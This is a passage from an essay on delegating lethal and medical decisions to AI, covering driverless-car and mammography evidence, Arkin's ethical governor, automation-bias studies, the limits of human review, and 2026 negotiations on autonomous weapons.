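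The result also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a self-driving car that replaces a sober, well-rested driver prevents fewer crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low". Waymo's cars are also new, which may make the comparison unfair. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that allowed for this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the driving population as a whole, and 90 percent fewer than people in recent cars with modern driver assistance.

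So the second step of the argument is probably true of Waymo's cars in the places where they drive, but it isn't true of driverless cars in general. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A minister who approved it because "driverless cars are safer" would bear serious responsibility for the resulting crashes.

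### A second reader for mammograms

The best-designed experiment comes from medicine, though its AI mostly advised radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI program marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan.

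In a breast cancer screening trial, screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got the all-clear. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

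The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer reported this as a 12 percent reduction, but the result is compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial shows that AI was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

In this trial, radiologists with a program did better than radiologists without one. The trial didn't test the program alone, so it doesn't show that hospitals could do without radiologists. The argument from fewer errors supports whichever arrangement produces the fewest, and that may include a person. The program did, however, decide which scans only one radiologist would read, and a woman whose cancer that radiologist missed might reasonably object.

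These results show that more cancers were found, but they don't measure whether fewer people died. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín warns that better prediction can turn healthy people into patients-in-waiting, with more tests and appointments for diseases they may never develop. If so, some of a program's successes could also burden the people it screens.

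### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the argument to war. Soldiers sometimes shoot prisoners out of fear or revenge. A robot has neither motive, and it doesn't have to fire first to protect itself. Slides from Tufts University quote Arkin as saying he doesn't believe an unmanned system can be perfectly ethical on the battlefield. It would only have to do better than people. Routledge, which publishes his 2009 book on the subject, describes the first steps towards such robots as "within reach in the future".

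Arkin's team built a prototype of what he calls an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes attacks and the part that fires. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works as follows:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
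2. It checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks whether the orders require an attack. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings.
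5. It compares the remaining harm with the importance of the target, on a scale from 1 to 5, and permits the attack only if the harm is low enough.

If the governor blocks an attack, it also reports which rule the attack would have broken, so that the robot or its operator can make a new plan. If a target has surrendered, the governor sends friendly forces a request to take a prisoner.

The team tried this on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral and proposed to bomb them, but the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected places. In another, an enemy convoy was driving between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

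A weapon that obeys its rules perfectly can still kill civilians, and people decide how many deaths the rules allow. The prototype's rules allow no harm to bystanders in an attack on a target of importance 1, but a lot in an attack on a target of importance 5. The researchers made up these limits for the demonstration, but an army would have to set real ones.

The evidence for Arkin's claim is far weaker than the evidence for driverless cars. His team used invented figures for the weapons and assumed that the drone could identify its targets. The tests show that the program applies the rule about cemeteries once it has been told there is a cemetery, but not that a drone over a real town would recognise a funeral. Nobody compared the governor with soldiers. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such projects get "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department,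 so he didn't know whether the department would use the design.

Sensors are much better now, which helps with identification. But the people who draw the robot's permitted zone may still be angry, even if the robot isn't. The design also lets operators override rules, so a vengeful officer could switch off the rule that would have stopped him.

### Fewer errors for most people and more for some

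Even solid evidence that a machine makes fewer errors may not be enough. Say that doctors make 10,000 decisions about sepsis and 300 of them are fatal errors, while the program would make only 200. Of these patients, 1,000 come from a rural district whose clinics keep poor records, and the program does badly with them:

| | Fatal errors by doctors | Fatal errors by the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rural patients | 30 (3 percent) | 120 (12 percent) |
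| 9,000 other patients | 270 (3 percent) | 80 (0.9 percent) |
| All 10,000 | 300 (3 percent) | 200 (2 percent) |

The program saves 190 of the other patients, but 90 more rural patients die. If a test reported only the totals, its results would favor the program without showing the additional rural deaths.

The hospital could let the program decide for the 9,000 and leave the rural patients to the doctors. This would result in 80 + 30 = 110 fatal errors, fewer than either would make alone. Defenders of delegation should welcome this, since they never argued that machines must decide everything. It works if the hospital can tell in advance which patients belong to the group and still has enough doctors who know how to treat sepsis. It becomes more awkward if the group is a race, because the hospital would then be using patients' race to decide whether a doctor or the program makes decisions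 about their treatment.

If the minister has to choose one method for everybody, she has to decide how much worse a death in the rural group is, if at all. Let each rural death count as w ordinary deaths. The program does less harm if

80 + 120w < 270 + 30w

which simplifies to 90w < 190, or w < 2.1. She should therefore reject the program only if she thinks a rural death is more than about twice as bad as any other. That would be hard to justify on its own, but she might think that rural patients have put up with poor hospitals for years and shouldn't now die so that city patients can be safer.

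A defender can also point out that a patient who didn't know where she lived would choose the program, because it lowers her risk from 3 percent to 2. But rural patients know where they live, and the program quadruples their risk. Still, the defender is right that keeping the doctors isn't neutral either, because 190 other people would die who could have lived. The objection about rural patients would disappear if the program became as good with them as with everyone else.

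Sometimes the group consists of situations rather than people. Jang cites a 2024 study in which Abdel-Aty and Ding found that accidents were less likely with automated vehicles than with human drivers in most of the situations they matched, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. The study included cars with driver assistance, where a person is still driving, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are less safe than human drivers at those hours. If they were, the company could keep them off the road then.

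### The same mistake everywhere

Copies of a program all make the same mistakes, while individual doctors make different ones. If 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of failing to recognise sepsis on a given day, and they fail independently, about one fails per day and its neighbours can take its patients. If they all run the same faulty program, they all fail together on about one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but when every hospital fails at once, none can take another's patients.

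Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after its cars couldn't handle floods, as Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) mentions. CBT News also notes several recent recalls. Defenders can use these examples to support their case, since a company can correct every copy of its software at once. When a surgeon learns from a fatal mistake, most others don't. Governments could also require hospitals to use several different programs.

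Better machines would make shared faults rarer but might make them more damaging. Once a program has worked well for ten years, more hospitals will rely on it and fewer doctors will remember how to manage without it.

Floods are also an example of conditions that differ from those in which a system has performed well. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because its cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The record therefore supports using the cars on such roads, but provides little evidence of how they would drive in a mountain village in the snow. A company can deal with this by expanding slowly and measuring the results as it goes. People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, so it is fair to compare the car in the village with a human driver who has never seen snow either.

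This answer is much less reassuring for drones in war than for cars in snow, because an enemy will study a drone's weaknesses. If fighters learn that the drone never attacks near a cemetery, they will camp in one. If they learn how it recognises a surrender, they may fake surrenders until an officer removes the rule that spares people who surrender. A better drone would be harder to fool, but the enemy would keep looking for new tricks.

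### Safer attacks, but more of them

The comparison so far has been of errors per decision, with the number of decisions fixed, but cheap machines may increase that number. If an army's pilots kill two civilians in every ten attacks, it might switch to drones that kill one. With pilots, 100 attacks a year killed 20 civilians. If drones are so cheap, and so safe for the army's own side, that it now makes 300 attacks a year, it kills 30 civilians, even though each attack is less dangerous to them.

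The same calculation is much less worrying for cars. With 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, people would have to travel more than three times as far before the total number of crashes rose. They would also get something they want from the extra journeys.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that the number of attacks is a separate question, which governments and voters should settle directly. Some additional attacks may be justified, for example if a small country is running out of soldiers to resist an invasion. It would be strange to make weapons kill more civilians per attack just to discourage their use.

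That is a fair reply, but it assumes that governments will restrain themselves for some other reason. The deaths of their own soldiers are part of what restrains them now, and drones remove that restraint. Unlike the objection about rural patients, this one gets stronger as the machines improve, because a government that expects to lose no soldiers and kill few civilians has less reason to look for an alternative to war.

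## Whether human approval keeps a decision human

Many governments want the accuracy of machines but still want people to make the decisions, so they have the system recommend and a person decide. A program flags a patient as having sepsis or a truck as carrying ammunition, and a doctor or an officer approves the recommendation before anyone acts on it. In theory, the person and the machine catch each other's mistakes, and somebody is responsible for the result. Whether this works in practice depends on how people respond to a machine's advice, which researchers have measured.

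### What the approval has to achieve

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want meaningful human control, but for years nobody defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it.

One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a drone bombs a building with no children in it. If it would also have bombed the building with children inside, it did the right thing by luck. Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so perfectly, but by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

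The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. For example, nobody meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave the moral decisions to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is.

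A system could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without anyone approving individual attacks. An officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop", but does nothing to help meet either condition. Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders understand these weapons well enough yet.

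On their account, a weapon that can't obey the laws of war is under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly uses it to carry out an unlawful attack, because it does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. They accept this, since they never claimed that control makes a system good. So campaigners who demand only control are asking for less than they want. Somebody also has to specify whose reasons are relevant, since a hospital program might track its manager's reasons very well and its patients' hardly at all.

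So a person's approval is useful if it supplies something the system lacks, such as noticing the children.

### Changing one's mind for a machine

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to act as drone operators. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

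In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent at first to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer in 67.3 percent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from chance. When the robot agreed, participants became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

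The game tested memory for symbols, which is not how armies identify targets, and nobody told participants how well the robot was doing. Changing your answer is reasonable if you are unsure and think your adviser is clever, and participants who rated the robot as more intelligent did so more often. Participants also gave up correct answers less readily than wrong ones. But a reviewer who has little to go on except the machine's recommendation is in much the same position.

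People seem to rely on AI most when they know a little about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after the AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most.

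These rates are much lower than Holbrook's, partly because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. They also don't measure automation bias directly, since switching is right when the advice is right. The curve does suggest that a short course on AI could make officers trust it more without improving their judgment of when to trust it.

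Professional skill gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
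|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures don't predict how often this would happen in a clinic, because few hospitals would buy a program that was wrong in 30 percent of cases. But these were specialists reading the kind of images they were trained to read, and even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

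Human reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI, and asked them to check each against a table. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like misspelled numbers but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who liked AI missed more errors than people who were sceptical of it, so a hospital might consider attitudes to AI when choosing reviewers.

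The researchers made up the advice in all of these experiments. Results with real language models are mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias with a leading model even when it was wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors seem to have made the opposite mistake, by making too little use of a language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 percent for doctors with the model and 74 percent for those without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

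*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign of doctors copying from the chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is reassuring about automation bias, but the doctors may also have paid the chatbot little attention.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

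*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used an effect size, g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

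Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows both patterns. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent. When classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well without AI. AI has also improved a lot since June 2023, so human review probably makes results worse on more tasks now than it did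 then.

Whether this counts against review depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. Adding a doctor may reduce accuracy if the program would otherwise act alone, but adding the program will probably improve accuracy if doctors would otherwise decide alone, even if they sometimes overrule it wrongly. Opponents of delegation can therefore accept the meta-analysis and still prefer to combine the two, as long as they admit that the combination may be less accurate than the program alone.

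### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer doesn't know which ones are wrong but thinks she ought to reject some, so she rejects 5 percent at random. On average, she will catch 5 of the wrong recommendations and overrule 45 sound ones, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 140 (95 + 45).

To improve the results she has to be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones she rejects, and f the share of sound ones she rejects. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

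e × c > (1 − e) × f

If e is 10 percent, c must be more than nine times f. If engineers improve the system until only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, c must be more than 99 times f. An update that makes the system more accurate can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if she works exactly as she did before.

This treats all errors as equally bad, which an officer approving air strikes might dispute. If killing an innocent person counts as ten units of harm and sparing a legitimate target counts as one, approving all 1,000 strikes causes 1,000 units of harm. Random review causes 950 + 45 = 995, so it helps slightly, but calling off every strike causes only 900. If wrongful deaths matter that much, the army should stop acting on this system's recommendations rather than refuse some of them at random.

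The reviewer also needs time. At 20 seconds a case, she can review 1,000 cases in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes a case, she needs nearly 167 hours, or a little over four weeks of full-time work. If 1,000 recommendations arrive every day, the organisation needs 21 reviewers working at that pace.

Suppose she spends ten minutes on each case, opening the file and checking the facts, and so catches 60 of the 100 errors and overrules only 18 of the 900 sound recommendations. That leaves 40 + 18 = 58 wrong decisions instead of 100, and takes about four hours' work for each error avoided. The time is well spent if an error means a death. But an organisation that bought the system to save labour will be tempted to allow only 20 seconds per case, and it can still say that a person approved every one.

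More time doesn't guarantee this improvement. When Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences between people, those who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Policies that assume review works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and official documents that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get around these restrictions by having a person sign off. Others require that officials keep their discretion or that their involvement be "meaningful". The documents don't define "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other information.

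Green argues that there is little evidence for any of this. American judges can already override risk scores, and they often do so to jail people whose scores favor release. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. London police thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

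Some of this evidence is open to dispute because a judge may know something that isn't in the file, as in the bail study. Green also mentions a success in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their program's errors. But occasional successes aren't enough for a policy that relies on review everywhere.

Regulators have sometimes tried to detect rubber-stamping by looking at how often reviewers disagree with the system. This test is unreliable. If 1 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 percent of the time, and so does someone who rejects one case in a hundred at random. A better test would be to slip in some recommendations the organisation knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

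Green argues that poor human review does harm, because it makes people comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who approved its output, whom critics call a "moral crumple zone". Green says an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs constant correction. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

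### Lavender and the approval of targets

Militaries have already learned that people may fail to correct a machine. Horowitz and Kahn recall that in 2003, faults in the Patriot air defence system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation's habit of leaving the system on its automated settings also contributed. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* concludes that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it.

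Critics have the same worry about Lavender. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) includes it among several Israeli systems that reportedly automate the identification and prioritisation of targets. Jacobin also writes that an AI system has selected targets in Gaza, and links to a report on Lavender by +972 Magazine. If an officer approves each name, Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, so a ban on such weapons wouldn't cover it. How much of a check the approval provides then depends on how long the officer spends on each name, how many wrong names the army is prepared to accept, and whether the officer sees any evidence that didn't come from the system. The army's records could settle this, but without them outsiders can only compare allegations with what the army is willing to disclose.

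Radeljić argues that such systems divide responsibility among so many people that nobody is fully responsible for a killing, and that a state can then blame civilian deaths on a computer's misjudgement. He calls the result "genocide by algorithm", though Israel denies committing genocide.

His worry about responsibility is reasonable, but Königs's point about recklessness also applies to hasty approvals. If a general knows that a tenth of the names on a list are wrong and still orders officers to approve them in seconds, the general is responsible for the resulting deaths. Responsibility is hard to assign when the people who set the pace of approvals never learned how often the system was wrong, though they may still be at fault for not finding out.

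### What makes a review effective

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can't do much if she has only the system's output. She needs independent evidence, such as a second camera, a phone call to the ward, or an examination of the patient. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone because the two made different mistakes. This benefit depends on their opinions being at least partly independent, and a doctor who reads the machine's diagnosis first may repeat its mistake.

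One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance, and that explanations reduce it too when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. But Holbrook's participants answered first and still deferred to the robot more than half the time. They could not check the robot's answer afterwards, so deciding first probably helps most when a disagreement leads someone to look again.

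Changing overseers' work is likely to achieve more than telling them to be careful. Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), overseers are meant to "remain aware" of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training along with better design and processes. But Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

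Reviewers also need the authority to refuse without being penalised or given extra work. Even a little extra work can reduce refusals. When Beck and colleagues required people to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, people rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors, though overall accuracy didn't fall because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A nurse who has to write a page to overrule a program but only click once to accept its recommendation will feel the same pressure to approve, as will an officer whose superior counts approved targets. An organisation can require a short reason for approvals as well as refusals, and can stop ranking staff by speed.

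Sometimes it is better to divide the task in advance than to have someone review the machine's whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the machine only the parts it does better than people. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this, and their average gain was too uncertain to rule out chance.

### Approval as accountability

Some defenders of human approval would say that it matters even if the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy, because someone has looked at the case and agreed to the decision. The patient can ask the reviewer why, and a court can make her explain. If a government orders something monstrous, she can refuse, whereas a program built to carry out the order will not. A society might reasonably accept some extra errors in exchange, just as it accepts that juries make mistakes.

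This is a serious argument, and accountability may also improve the review itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

A reviewer can account only for what she was able to consider. If she had 20 seconds and saw only the recommendation, she can truthfully tell the patient only that she followed it. Once the patient knows who approved the decision, he may be less likely to ask who decided that 20 seconds was enough. This kind of approval therefore provides less accountability than having no reviewer but a named director who must answer publicly for the system's errors.

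The strength of the argument also depends on how many errors human review adds. In the example of the random reviewer, review leads to 40 more wrong decisions than no review would. Few patients with sepsis would accept that to have a doctor's name on the form, particularly if the hospital could let them complain to a person afterwards. Someone killed by a missile can't complain afterwards, so it matters much more that a person can refuse the strike beforehand. But commanders also have the strongest reasons to hurry these decisions.

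## Rules on machines that use lethal force

A commander who has seconds to approve a strike is a weak safeguard, so many governments want rules about the weapons as well as the people who approve their use. They could ban some autonomous weapons, limit where and for how long others operate, or simply insist that existing law applies. These proposals depend on different moral arguments, and each is only as good as the argument behind it:

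| Rule | Main argument for it | What would weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users can't predict | Nobody can control, or fairly answer for, what they couldn't foresee | Tests that make the weapons predictable |
| Ban weapons aimed at people | A machine that selects a person to kill violates his dignity | Doubts that this differs from a mine or a shell |
| Limit targets, area and duration | A commander who knows the conditions is still making the decision | Conditions that change after launch |
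| Require "appropriate" human judgement | Commanders must stay responsible | Approvals made without time or information |
| Apply existing law and add nothing | What matters is how many civilians die | Evidence that autonomous weapons kill more of them |
| Keep people in control of nuclear launches | A mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible | Very little |

### Ban some, restrict the rest

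The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments support a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons. States would prohibit those that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the laws of war, including unpredictable weapons and any that target human beings directly. They would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* explains that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the ICRC has also asked for humans to supervise the weapons and be able to step in and switch them off.

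The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses Matthias's worry about machines that learn. A commander who can't tell what a weapon will attack can't judge whether the attack is lawful. This part of the ban would matter less as better testing made weapons easier to predict.

The ban on machines targeting people has two justifications. The first is dignity, which underlies the ICRC's objection to "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". The second is that soldiers are protected from attack as soon as they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a machine may fail to detect this. If machines could detect it reliably, only the dignity argument would still support the ban.

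But a ban on targeting people directly fits the dignity argument poorly. The drone that destroyed the lieutenant's fuel truck was aimed at the truck, so this ban would not cover it, even though it killed him without anyone considering him individually. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a wider rule prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". This might cover a drone that targets trucks, since trucks at the front nearly always have drivers, but it would then cover most of the weapons that armies want.

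The limits on area and duration are easier to defend, because they reduce harm even if the weapon gets no better. Suppose a drone that hunts tanks mistakes one in 200 civilian vehicles for a tank. If a commander sends it over a short stretch of road for half an hour, and four civilian vehicles pass, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 2 percent. If it searches a province for a week, it may encounter 20,000 civilian vehicles and attack about 100. The commander can also look over the stretch of road beforehand, which he can't do with a province.

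These limits will make autonomous weapons less useful to armies. One reason to make a drone autonomous is that the enemy can jam its radio link, and nobody can supervise a drone they can't contact. A rule requiring supervision throughout the flight would therefore exclude many of the drones for which autonomy is most useful, but limits set before launch would still allow them.

### The American directive

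The United States does not ban autonomous weapons but has a policy on them, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not explicitly require a person to approve each target. American officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so a ship's defences against incoming missiles may need less human involvement than an attack on a town.

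The 2023 directive also requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These rules overlap with the ICRC's second tier, and a weapon that met them would probably be safer than one whose operator approved every attack without evaluating it.

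The weakness is that the department judges itself. It decides what "appropriate" means and can waive the review in urgent cases, which are likely to be common in a war. A later secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress or any other country. Pressure to use more autonomy is growing, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

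### Is the existing law enough?

The United States and Russia both argue that a treaty is unnecessary because the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid weapons that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and they apply whether a person or a machine picks the target.

This gives opponents of a treaty a neat argument. If an autonomous weapon can't obey the law, using it is already illegal, so a new ban adds nothing. If it can obey the law, banning it might deprive armies of a weapon that would spare civilians. An American working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, makes the second point. It argues that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that experience shows autonomy can "reduce the risks to civilians". It adds that hampering such innovation would go against the humanitarian purpose of the talks.

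Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, but this claim still needs the kind of evidence that exists for driverless cars. The ICRC replies that promoters often claim new weapons will be more humane, yet the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". The ICRC's comparison isn't controlled either, because those wars might have been as bad or worse without the technology.

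The first half of the argument is weaker. A general rule against indiscriminate weapons leaves each army to judge its own drones, and armies seldom conclude that their own weapons break the rule. Outsiders can more easily check a specific rule, such as one against leaving a drone to search for targets for a week. Austria made a similar point at a meeting in September, warning of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

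In 1995, states also banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. Russia and the United States have since joined the agreement. Such a laser can be aimed at one enemy soldier's eyes, so it need not be indiscriminate. The ban therefore makes sense only if some ways of hurting soldiers are unacceptable even when the target is lawful. The dignity argument against autonomous weapons relies on the same principle. But anyone can recognise permanent blindness as an injury, whereas victims may be unable to tell whether a machine or a human selected them.

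### From the first talks to the experts' report

The blinding-laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

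The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and countries have been much less divided there. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that on 6 November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution urged the experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". It didn't call for negotiations to start, which disappointed the campaign, so a country could vote for it without supporting a treaty.

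The experts adopted their report in September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They agreed that complying with the laws of war requires human control and judgement, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects. But Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations, to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. It covered only the laws of war rather than all international law.

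These cuts left the report without any mention of ethics, so it has no obvious place for the claim that killing by machine violates dignity. Removing traceability also weakens the link to Sparrow's argument about responsibility, though the report does include measures on accountability. The remaining text mostly concerns whether weapons can obey existing law, which is the focus Washington and Moscow prefer.

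The experts also agreed on how to describe lethal autonomous weapons, which they had not managed before. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used much the usual description. In September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its makers designed it for. According to a United Nations transcript, he also distinguished between a particular group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves and a category of targets from which the machine chooses.

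This distinction helps classify the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine. The drone seems to fall outside the description if its operators chose a particular service station and it merely flew there, but it falls inside if they set it to find gas tanks and it selected that station. Nobody could tell from the wreckage which had happened, so a treaty based on the distinction would need access to the army's records.

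### Five days and a night in Geneva

The CCW's members began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year, and Pope Leo backed the call for binding rules.

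A majority of the members agreed with them. In September, 70 of the 128 had already supported moving to negotiations, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Human Rights Watch. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

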